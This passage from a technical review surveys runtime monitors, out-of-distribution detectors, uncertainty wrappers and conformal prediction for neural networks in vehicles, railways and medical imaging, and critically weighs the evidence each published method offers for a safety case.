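SafeML, an earlier method from outside WAISE, compares the whole distribution of recent data with that of the training data. It computes a curve for each, showing the share of values at or below each point, and measures the gap between the curves. The gap tends to grow as accuracy falls, and it can be measured without the correct answers, which are rarely available while a system is operating. SafeML was first applied to tables and later to images. *StaDRe and StaDRo* (Akram, Ambekar and colleagues, 2022) extended it to time-series forecasts.

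They mainly use the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between the two curves. If the training values are 1, 2 and 3 and the recent values are 2, 3 and 4, the distance is 1. StaDRo, their robustness check, splits held-out validation data into windows and records each window's distance from the training data and the model's error on it. A fitted quadratic curve then gives the distance at which the error reaches a chosen limit. In operation, the model counts as robust for a new window if

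$$\frac{\text{distance of the new window}}{\text{distance at the error limit}} \le 1$$

In their experiments, Akram and colleagues predicted the next day's closing price for five stocks. For two of the stocks, they give results for 24 windows of 70 data points each. The error limit was 500 for Google and 8.5 for JP Morgan.

| Window | Distance | Forecast error | StaDRo result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
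| Google, 490–560 | 1,331 | 284 | Robust |
| Google, 560–630 | 1,739 | 620 | Not robust |
| JP Morgan, 350–420 | 78.9 | 3.3 | Robust |
| JP Morgan, 420–490 | 66.7 | 7.2 | Robust |
| JP Morgan, 700–770 | 105.0 | 10.4 | Not robust |

All 24 results agree with the actual errors. But the windows come from the same validation data as the curve, so the agreement is weak evidence about new data. The agreement also depends on the error limit. The second JP Morgan window in the table is closer to the training data than the first but has more than twice the error. With a limit of 5, no distance threshold could have accepted the first and rejected the second.

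Akram and colleagues used only datasets with a shift between training and validation, so the experiments provide little evidence about false alarms in a stable environment. The distance also ignores the order of the values. A price that climbs steadily from 100 to 200 produces the same curve as one that falls steadily from 200 to 100, although a forecaster trained only on rising prices might fail badly on the falling one.

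Their other measure, StaDRe, does take order into account when it matches a new sequence $X^*$ to a cluster $c$ of similar training sequences. It then combines the model's mean squared error on members of that cluster with a relative distance:

$$\text{StaDRe}(X^*) = \frac{1}{2}\left(2 - \text{MSE}_c - \frac{f(c, X^*)}{f(c, O)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the distance between distributions and $O$ is a series of zeros. A mean squared error of 0.1 and a distance ratio of 0.3 give a reliability of 0.8. Reliability rose with performance in the experiments. However, zero is an awkward reference point because the data run from −1 to 1, so a cluster of ordinary mid-range values can lie very close to it. The denominator then becomes tiny, and a harmless change can sharply reduce the reliability.

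### Visual patterns and prototypes

A monitor can check whether a single image contains the expected parts. *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called CODE, which adds four or six pattern detectors per class to an existing image classifier without retraining it. No one specifies the patterns in advance. Training rewards each detector for responding strongly to a single small region of the image and penalises several detectors for responding to the same region.

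For a new image, CODE takes each detector's strongest response $H_i$ and compares it with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its responses on training images of that class:

$$C_i = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

CODE averages these values within each class and weights the classes by the classifier's own probabilities. A response equal to the training mean gives 0.5, and one two standard deviations lower gives 0.12. If two of a bird's four patterns match normally and two are that weak, the class score is 0.31. A typical bird scores only about 0.5, so the "confidence" is not a probability of being right. CODE can also show the user which patterns it found, each next to an example from the training data. If the classifier labels an image as a bird but CODE finds no wings, tail or beak, the user can easily see the mistake.

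On OpenOOD, a standard collection of benchmarks, the version of CODE with four patterns detected OOD images slightly less well than the simplest baseline, the classifier's highest softmax percentage. Its average AUROC was 80.0% on OOD images similar to the training data and 86.8% on very different ones, compared with 81.9% and 87.9% for the baseline. The best averages were 86.9% and 93.1%, from two different methods.

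CODE did better on a test that Xu-Darme and colleagues designed themselves. They added increasing amounts of noise, blur, darkness or rotation to normal images and measured how consistently the average confidence fell. CODE had the highest average rank correlation, 0.75, against 0.54 for the softmax baseline. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the baseline's average confidence tended to rise as noise increased. But rank correlation captures only the direction of change, so a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 counts as much as a drop from 0.50 to 0.05, though only the larger drop would help a monitor. With rotation, every method's confidence, including CODE's, recovered at certain angles instead of falling steadily.

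Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, build the detection of unusual inputs into the classifier. Their network compresses an image to a point, compares that point with a learned prototype for each class, and reconstructs the image from it. An image is suspicious if its point has an unusual position relative to the prototypes or its reconstruction is poor. Training keeps normal images within a region around their prototype but does not collapse them to a single point, because the network could not reconstruct the differences between images that share a point.

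They tested it on pictures from a camera on a commuter train, with 8,351 people, 8,340 trains and 5,001 false detections that served as OOD data. The AUROC was 88.8%, among the best of the methods compared. Orglmeister and colleagues attribute this partly to the pictures' similar angles, weather and lighting. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the AUROC for similar OOD images was only 65.3%, and the network classified just 48.8% of normal images correctly, compared with 77.1% for several of its competitors. Losing that much accuracy may add more errors than the monitor catches. Hodge and colleagues name this link between the detector and the network's accuracy as the drawback of detectors that form part of the model.

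### Rules about the world

People often know things about the inputs that no statistic of the training data expresses, such as that a stop sign is a red octagon. dblp lists Konstantin Kirchheim's *Towards Deep Anomaly Detection with Structured Knowledge Representations* for WAISE 2023 and Kirchheim and Frank Ortmeier's *Language Models as Reasoners for Out-of-Distribution Detection* for WAISE 2024. In a related paper from a computer vision conference, *Out of Distribution Detection With Logical Reasoning* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2024), neural networks extract concepts from the input, and a reasoning system checks whether these are consistent with a set of logical rules. If the networks extract "stop sign", "octagon" and "blue", the input breaks the rule for stop signs and the monitor raises an alarm.

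This only works if the networks recognise the concepts correctly. If one of them outputs "red" because stop signs are usually red, the contradiction disappears. Strict rules can also reject valid inputs, such as a faded stop sign. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025), also from outside WAISE, therefore gives the rules weights, so that a violation makes an input less probable rather than impossible, and combines them with existing detectors. A language model could supply such knowledge without anyone writing the rules, but it would be harder to test. Hodge and colleagues warn that when models are trained on vast amounts of scraped data, that data may already include the supposedly unfamiliar examples.

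### From a detection score to safety evidence

AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, and a monitor catches 95% of them and falsely flags 5% of normal inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 OOD ones and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. The share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 495} \approx 16\%$$

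If only 0.1% of inputs are OOD, the share drops to about 2%. At ten images a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. A car can't brake that often, and a human operator would soon stop paying attention. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to specify a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Xu-Darme and colleagues computed the false-alarm rate at 95% detection but left it out of the published comparison for readability.

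Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce the false alarms. If successive images were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to about 0.01% and the detection rate from 95% to 86%. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so the actual reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

Waiting also uses up time that the fallback needs. A car at 50 km/h that is two seconds from a stationary pedestrian is about 28 metres away. Hard braking at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres, which leaves roughly one second for the camera, the network, the monitor and the brakes to react. A monitor that needs a long batch of inputs is useless in this situation, though it may still detect a slowly degrading camera. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long their detectors take, and that even fewer consider the worst case, which determines whether a detector can always meet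 a deadline.

The five missed inputs in the example may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what the network does with them. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "OOD" and "unsafe" as the same thing. A robot that has only seen white ceilings can drive safely under a black one, while a network can still make a dangerous error on a familiar-looking image. For a safety case, the relevant number is how many dangerous errors occur without a timely alarm. The detection rate is a poor substitute, especially because detectors do worst on OOD inputs that closely resemble normal inputs.

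Every detection rate also depends on which OOD data the developer chose. One established detector, based on the Mahalanobis distance, had an AUROC of 98.0% on a benchmark of handwritten digits but 42.9%, worse than guessing, on one of small photographs. The labels "near" and "far" are also unreliable. For CIFAR-100, most methods in Xu-Darme and colleagues' comparison detected the supposedly similar images more easily than the supposedly different ones. No test set can represent everything a system might encounter, so a result supports few claims beyond the kinds of input tested.

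The railway data are more relevant than most because the OOD examples are mistakes that an automatic detector made on recordings from normal train operation. They can support a claim about catching such mistakes on similar trains, but not about people the detector overlooks, because it never passes them to the monitor.

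## Estimating how likely an output is to be wrong

Neither a monitor for unfamiliar inputs nor the average error rate shows how far to trust the network on familiar inputs. A traffic-sign classifier that gets 0.54% of its test images wrong may do much better on a clear day and much worse in fog, so a car approaching a junction in fog needs the error rate for fog.

Researchers often divide uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from chance, and epistemic, which comes from missing knowledge. A paper at the first WAISE in 2018 argued that this boundary is too blurred for developers to work with and instead divided uncertainty by its three sources. Kläs and Jöckel show these sources as layers in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*. Model fit covers the errors that a model makes even on clean, typical data. Input quality adds the effect of rain, darkness or a dirty lens. Scope compliance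 adds the risk that the model is operating where nobody tested it, as when a classifier for German signs is used in New York. The tested scope can also be narrower than the developers think. If they collected all their images between May and October, they have probably never tested the classifier on signs covered in snow.

Most classifiers attach a percentage to each answer, which would be useful if it were well calibrated, so that answers marked 90% were right nine times in ten. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, note that most such values are not real probabilities and tend to be overconfident because they come from the training data. Developers can rescale them using fresh data, but the rescaled value still depends only on what the network computes from its input. A network that misclassifies a rain-smeared 80 speed-limit sign as a 50 may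 give the wrong answer a very high percentage, even if the car has a rain sensor that could have indicated a higher risk of error.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The WAISE paper *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposed estimating a network's uncertainty in a separate component around it, without changing the network. This uncertainty wrapper can use information that the network never receives, such as GPS position or a rain sensor's reading. A WAISE 2020 paper developed the idea into a framework, with pedestrian detection as its example.

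The developer first lists conditions that might cause errors and records them for many cases, together with whether the network was right. A decision tree then splits the cases by the condition that best separates errors from correct answers, and splits the resulting groups again. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, a paper from outside WAISE, give a simplified tree for pedestrian detection:

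| Situation | Estimated chance of error |
| --- | --- |
| Pedestrian up to 11.45 m away | 6% |
| Between 11.45 m and 15.49 m | 21% |
| Further away, higher visibility score | 39% |
| Further away, low visibility score | 74% |

A safety engineer can read this tree and object to it. The final error rates shouldn't come from the cases used to build the tree, because it may have fitted chance patterns in them. The developer therefore takes a separate calibration set chosen to represent the intended conditions, runs it through the tree, and counts the errors in each group. The wrapper reports an upper bound on the error rate rather than the observed rate.

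Suppose a group contains 1,000 independent calibration cases and no errors. The upper bound $u$ at 95% confidence solves

$$(1-u)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

If the true error rate were 0.3%, a run of 1,000 correct answers would occur 5% of the time. For an observed error rate of 1%, the upper bound is 1.7% with 1,000 cases and 4.7% with 100. A finer tree describes the situation more precisely but leaves fewer cases in each group, which raises the bounds. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so in a tree with 20 groups, about one may be too low. Gerber and colleagues asked for 99.99% confidence, which raises the bound for 1,000 error-free cases from 0.3% to 0.9%.

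A separate part of the wrapper estimates the probability $s$ that the network is outside its intended scope. According to Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, it can check fixed limits, such as a country's borders, or measure how closely current data resemble the development data. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and Sembach assume the worst, namely that every output there is wrong. The probability of a correct output is then the probability of being in scope times the probability of being correct in scope, which gives

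$$u_{\text{total}} = 1 - (1-u)(1-s)$$

With a bound of 2% and a 5% chance of being out of scope, the total is 6.9%.

Kläs and Jöckel illustrate this with three cases in which a network reads "speed limit 50" with, for instance, 99.99% confidence. The wrapper estimates the chance of error as below 0.2% in dry weather in Mannheim and below 1.7% at the same spot with 7 mm of rain. In New York the estimate is "below 100%", so the output is worthless however confident the network is.

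The scope probability is the least reliable number in the formula. A border check is reliable, but a similarity score isn't a probability, and a calibration set from inside the scope can't show how often a car will leave it. Fraunhofer IESE, where the wrapper's developers work, has since added an estimate of context uncertainty to a method based on statistical distances.

### How good the estimates are

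Kläs and Jöckel report that splitting the cases into groups helps the wrapper distinguish risky outputs from safe ones, that calibration makes the estimates more reliable, and that the confidence limits make overconfidence less likely. In a similar set-up, Gerber and colleagues recorded pedestrians up to 25 metres away in the CARLA simulator and ran a standard detector, YOLOv3, on the images. The calibration and evaluation datasets each had about 400,000 data points, with simulated weather drawn from ten years of German observations.

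The estimates were evaluated using the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of error and what happened, so lower scores are better. If the wrapper gives a 20% chance of error, the squared difference is 0.64 when the output is wrong and 0.04 when it is correct. The detector was wrong in about 28% of cases, and always predicting that rate would have scored 0.203. The decision tree scored 0.122.

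The tree's estimate can jump when almost nothing has changed. It rises from 6% to 21% when a pedestrian moves from 11.4 to 11.5 metres away. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives, and one of them, a random forest that averages many trees, had a slightly better Brier score of 0.119. But the part of the score that comes from underestimating the error rate was 0.059 for the forest and less than 0.000001 for the single tree. The single tree is therefore the better choice for a safety case, because an estimate that is too low can lead a car to rely on a wrong output.

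The calibration and evaluation data came from the same simulator and weather records, so these figures show that the wrapper works when the calibration data match the operating conditions. They support the 99.99% confidence level less strongly, because images from the same recorded sequence are not independent.

The same problem arises in the medical study by Jöckel and colleagues, which applied the wrapper to networks that identify blood cells. For one cell type, always quoting the average error rate gave a Brier score of 0.0047, and the wrapper lowered it to 0.0029, so the wrapper can add information even when a network is rarely wrong. The calibration set had 2.3 million measurements, but they came from only 33 people's blood samples. A bound that treats every cell as independent may greatly understate the uncertainty for a new person.

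Dependence also matters when a system combines successive outputs. If three images of a traffic sign each have a 10% chance of error, multiplying gives a 0.1% chance that all three are wrong. But fog or dirt on the sign can spoil all three, and the true chance may then be close to 10%. Groß and colleagues instead train the decision tree on factors drawn from the series, such as how many earlier outputs agree with the current answer and how many different answers the network has given. In tests on series of German traffic-sign images with added rain, darkness, dirt and other defects, combining outputs over time raised accuracy, and the new factors improved the uncertainty estimates.

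### Sets of answers and larger boxes

Sometimes a system can work with several possible answers. A car that has narrowed a speed limit sign down to 50 or 80 can drive at 50. Conformal prediction uses any existing model to produce a set of possible answers. The developer chooses a score $s(x, y)$ for how badly a candidate answer $y$ fits the model's output for input $x$. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the percentage the model gives that class. *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* notes that there appear to be no formal requirements on the score.

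In the split version of the method, the developer computes the scores of the correct answers for $n$ held-out calibration cases and sorts them from smallest to largest. For an error target $\alpha$, the cut-off and the prediction set are

$$\hat{q} = s_{(k)}, \quad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error target, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every class to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 15%. If the classifier gives 60% to "50", 30% to "80" and 6% to "30", the set contains "50" and "80".

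The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning equally likely to have arrived in any order. If no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the truth, lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the method assumes nothing about the model. A poor model can therefore reach 90% coverage, but its sets may be too large to be useful.

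The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has only one. With 99 independent calibration cases, the true coverage has a roughly 6% chance of being below 85%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses this weakness. A safety case that cites conformal coverage should therefore state the size of the calibration set.

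*Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees* (de Grancey et al., WAISE 2022) applies conformal prediction to the boxes that a detector draws around pedestrians. A simple score is the largest number of pixels by which the true box extends past any side of the predicted one. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 12 pixels, the system moves every side of each new box outwards by 12 pixels. A distant pedestrian's box of 40 by 100 pixels then nearly doubles in area, while a nearby one of 200 by 500 grows by only 17%. A margin proportional to the box's size makes the percentage increase more even.

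Enlarging the predicted boxes can greatly increase coverage. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), published outside WAISE, only 10.6% of the true boxes of detected signals lay entirely within the predicted box. With a target of 90%, adding a fixed margin raised this to 92.1% and a proportional margin raised it to 89.4%. Cheng and colleagues instead enlarged boxes by the largest correction in the training data, which gives no guarantee for new images.

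These percentages count only objects that the detector found. If it finds 65% of pedestrians and covers 90% of those, 58.5% of all pedestrians are inside a box. The guarantee can apply to each box or to each image. In an image with five people, a 90% chance per box means a 59% chance that all five boxes are large enough, if the errors are independent. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) tests both kinds of guarantee on railway signals, following de Grancey and colleagues' methods. For a vehicle that has to avoid everyone in view, the per-image guarantee is more useful, but it needs wider margins.

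### An average and the present situation

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, compared the two methods at WAISE. Both work with any model and both offer a probabilistic guarantee, but for different things:

| | Uncertainty wrapper | Conformal prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | The model's single answer, with an upper bound on its chance of error | A set or range of answers |
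| The developer chooses | How confident to be in the bound | How often the set should contain the truth |
| The guarantee is an average over | Cases in the same group of the tree | All cases, in the standard version |
| Main assumption | Independent, representative calibration cases | Exchangeable calibration and operating cases |

In tests, the wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of answers, combining the two methods worked best for adapting the set to the situation and for keeping coverage steady across situations.

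An overall average can hide a dangerous situation. Suppose 90% of driving takes place in clear weather, where the prediction sets contain the truth 95% of the time, and 10% in fog, where they contain it 45% of the time. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which meets a 90% target even though the sets miss the truth more than half the time in fog.

Developers can calibrate each group separately. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) finds that this gives much stronger guarantees but takes a lot of data. For 99.9% coverage, the formula requires at least 999 calibration cases per group, or almost 20,000 for 20 groups. The guarantee is still an average within each group. If the group "nearby pedestrian" includes people in dark clothing at night, the error rate for those people may be far above the group's bound.

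A shift in the data affects the two methods differently. If fog rises from 10% to 50% of driving, overall coverage in the example drops from 90% to 70% because the cut-off stays fixed. A wrapper whose tree includes fog handles this better, because its bound for fog still holds and it reports that bound more often. Neither method accounts for errors becoming more common within a group, for instance because a new type of headlight dazzles the camera. The scope check may catch such a change, but only if it monitors something that reveals it.

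### Withholding doubtful answers

A system can also refuse to use an answer that looks doubtful. In *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, a preprint from outside WAISE, Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023) argue that classifiers which always give their best guess are poorly suited to critical systems. The rest of the system can detect a missing answer, which makes it easier to handle than a wrong one.

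The SPROUT tool computes up to nine measures of uncertainty for each answer a classifier gives. One is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class. Another is whether a second classifier agrees, and a third is whether similar inputs receive the same answer. A detector combines the measures and either passes the answer on or withholds it.

Suppose a classifier gets 9,500 of 10,000 answers right, and the wrapper withholds 400 of the 500 wrong answers along with 600 correct ones. Of the 9,000 answers that remain, 100 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to 1.1%. But the system now gets no answer one time in ten. A train can brake when that happens, but a drone in flight needs another way to stay safe.

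Zoppi and colleagues report that SPROUT always detects a large share of the errors, and sometimes all of them. That share means little without the number of correct answers SPROUT also withholds, since a wrapper that withholds every answer would catch every error. SPROUT gives a yes-or-no decision without the bound on the error rate that an uncertainty wrapper provides, so a safety case would need a separate test of the errors SPROUT misses.

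### Failure rates for each situation

The estimates described so far do not change after calibration. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), also from outside WAISE, keeps updating its estimates with data from operation. Engineers divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and count successes and failures in each. The counts feed into Subjective Logic, the calculus that Burton, Herd and Zacchi used at WAISE 2024 to express doubt about a measured safety figure.

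Herd and colleagues tested a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a large set of driving images with labels for weather and time of day. For pedestrians, the results were as follows:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
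| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall recall of 65% badly overstates recall in fog at dawn or dusk, though it looks precise because it is based on almost 25,000 pedestrians. Herd and colleagues treat recall in those conditions as seemingly adequate but in need of more testing, yet their own data suggest it is worse than that. If the 22 cases are independent, the true recall there probably lies between 10% and 44%, which is already reason enough to keep the car off the road in such conditions.

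A wrapper might have hidden this. In the blood-cell study, Jöckel and colleagues removed groups with fewer than 50 or 200 calibration cases, depending on the cell type. A rule like that would merge the 22 pedestrians in fog into a larger, safer group. Keeping small groups also causes problems, because the number of situations multiplies with every added condition. Ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 situations, many with hardly any data.

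When it is also uncertain which situation the car is in, CUBICS splits each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the probability of fog is 80% and that of clear weather 20%, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 failures in fog and 0.2 in clear weather. Herd and colleagues tested what happens when evidence is assigned to the wrong situation and conclude that this mainly makes the situations look more alike.

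Common, easy situations produce so much data that even a small labelling error can outweigh the evidence from rare, dangerous ones. If just 5% of the clear daytime evidence were mislabelled as fog at dawn or dusk, their formula would raise the estimated recall in that fog from 25% to about 61%. The uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to below 0.01, making the false estimate look much better supported.

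CUBICS also gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so a detector that deteriorates can keep a favorable estimate for a long time. Each update also requires knowing whether the output was right. Developers can run a network in shadow mode, where it processes real traffic without controlling the car, but a pedestrian it misses counts as a miss only if another sensor or a human annotator finds that person.
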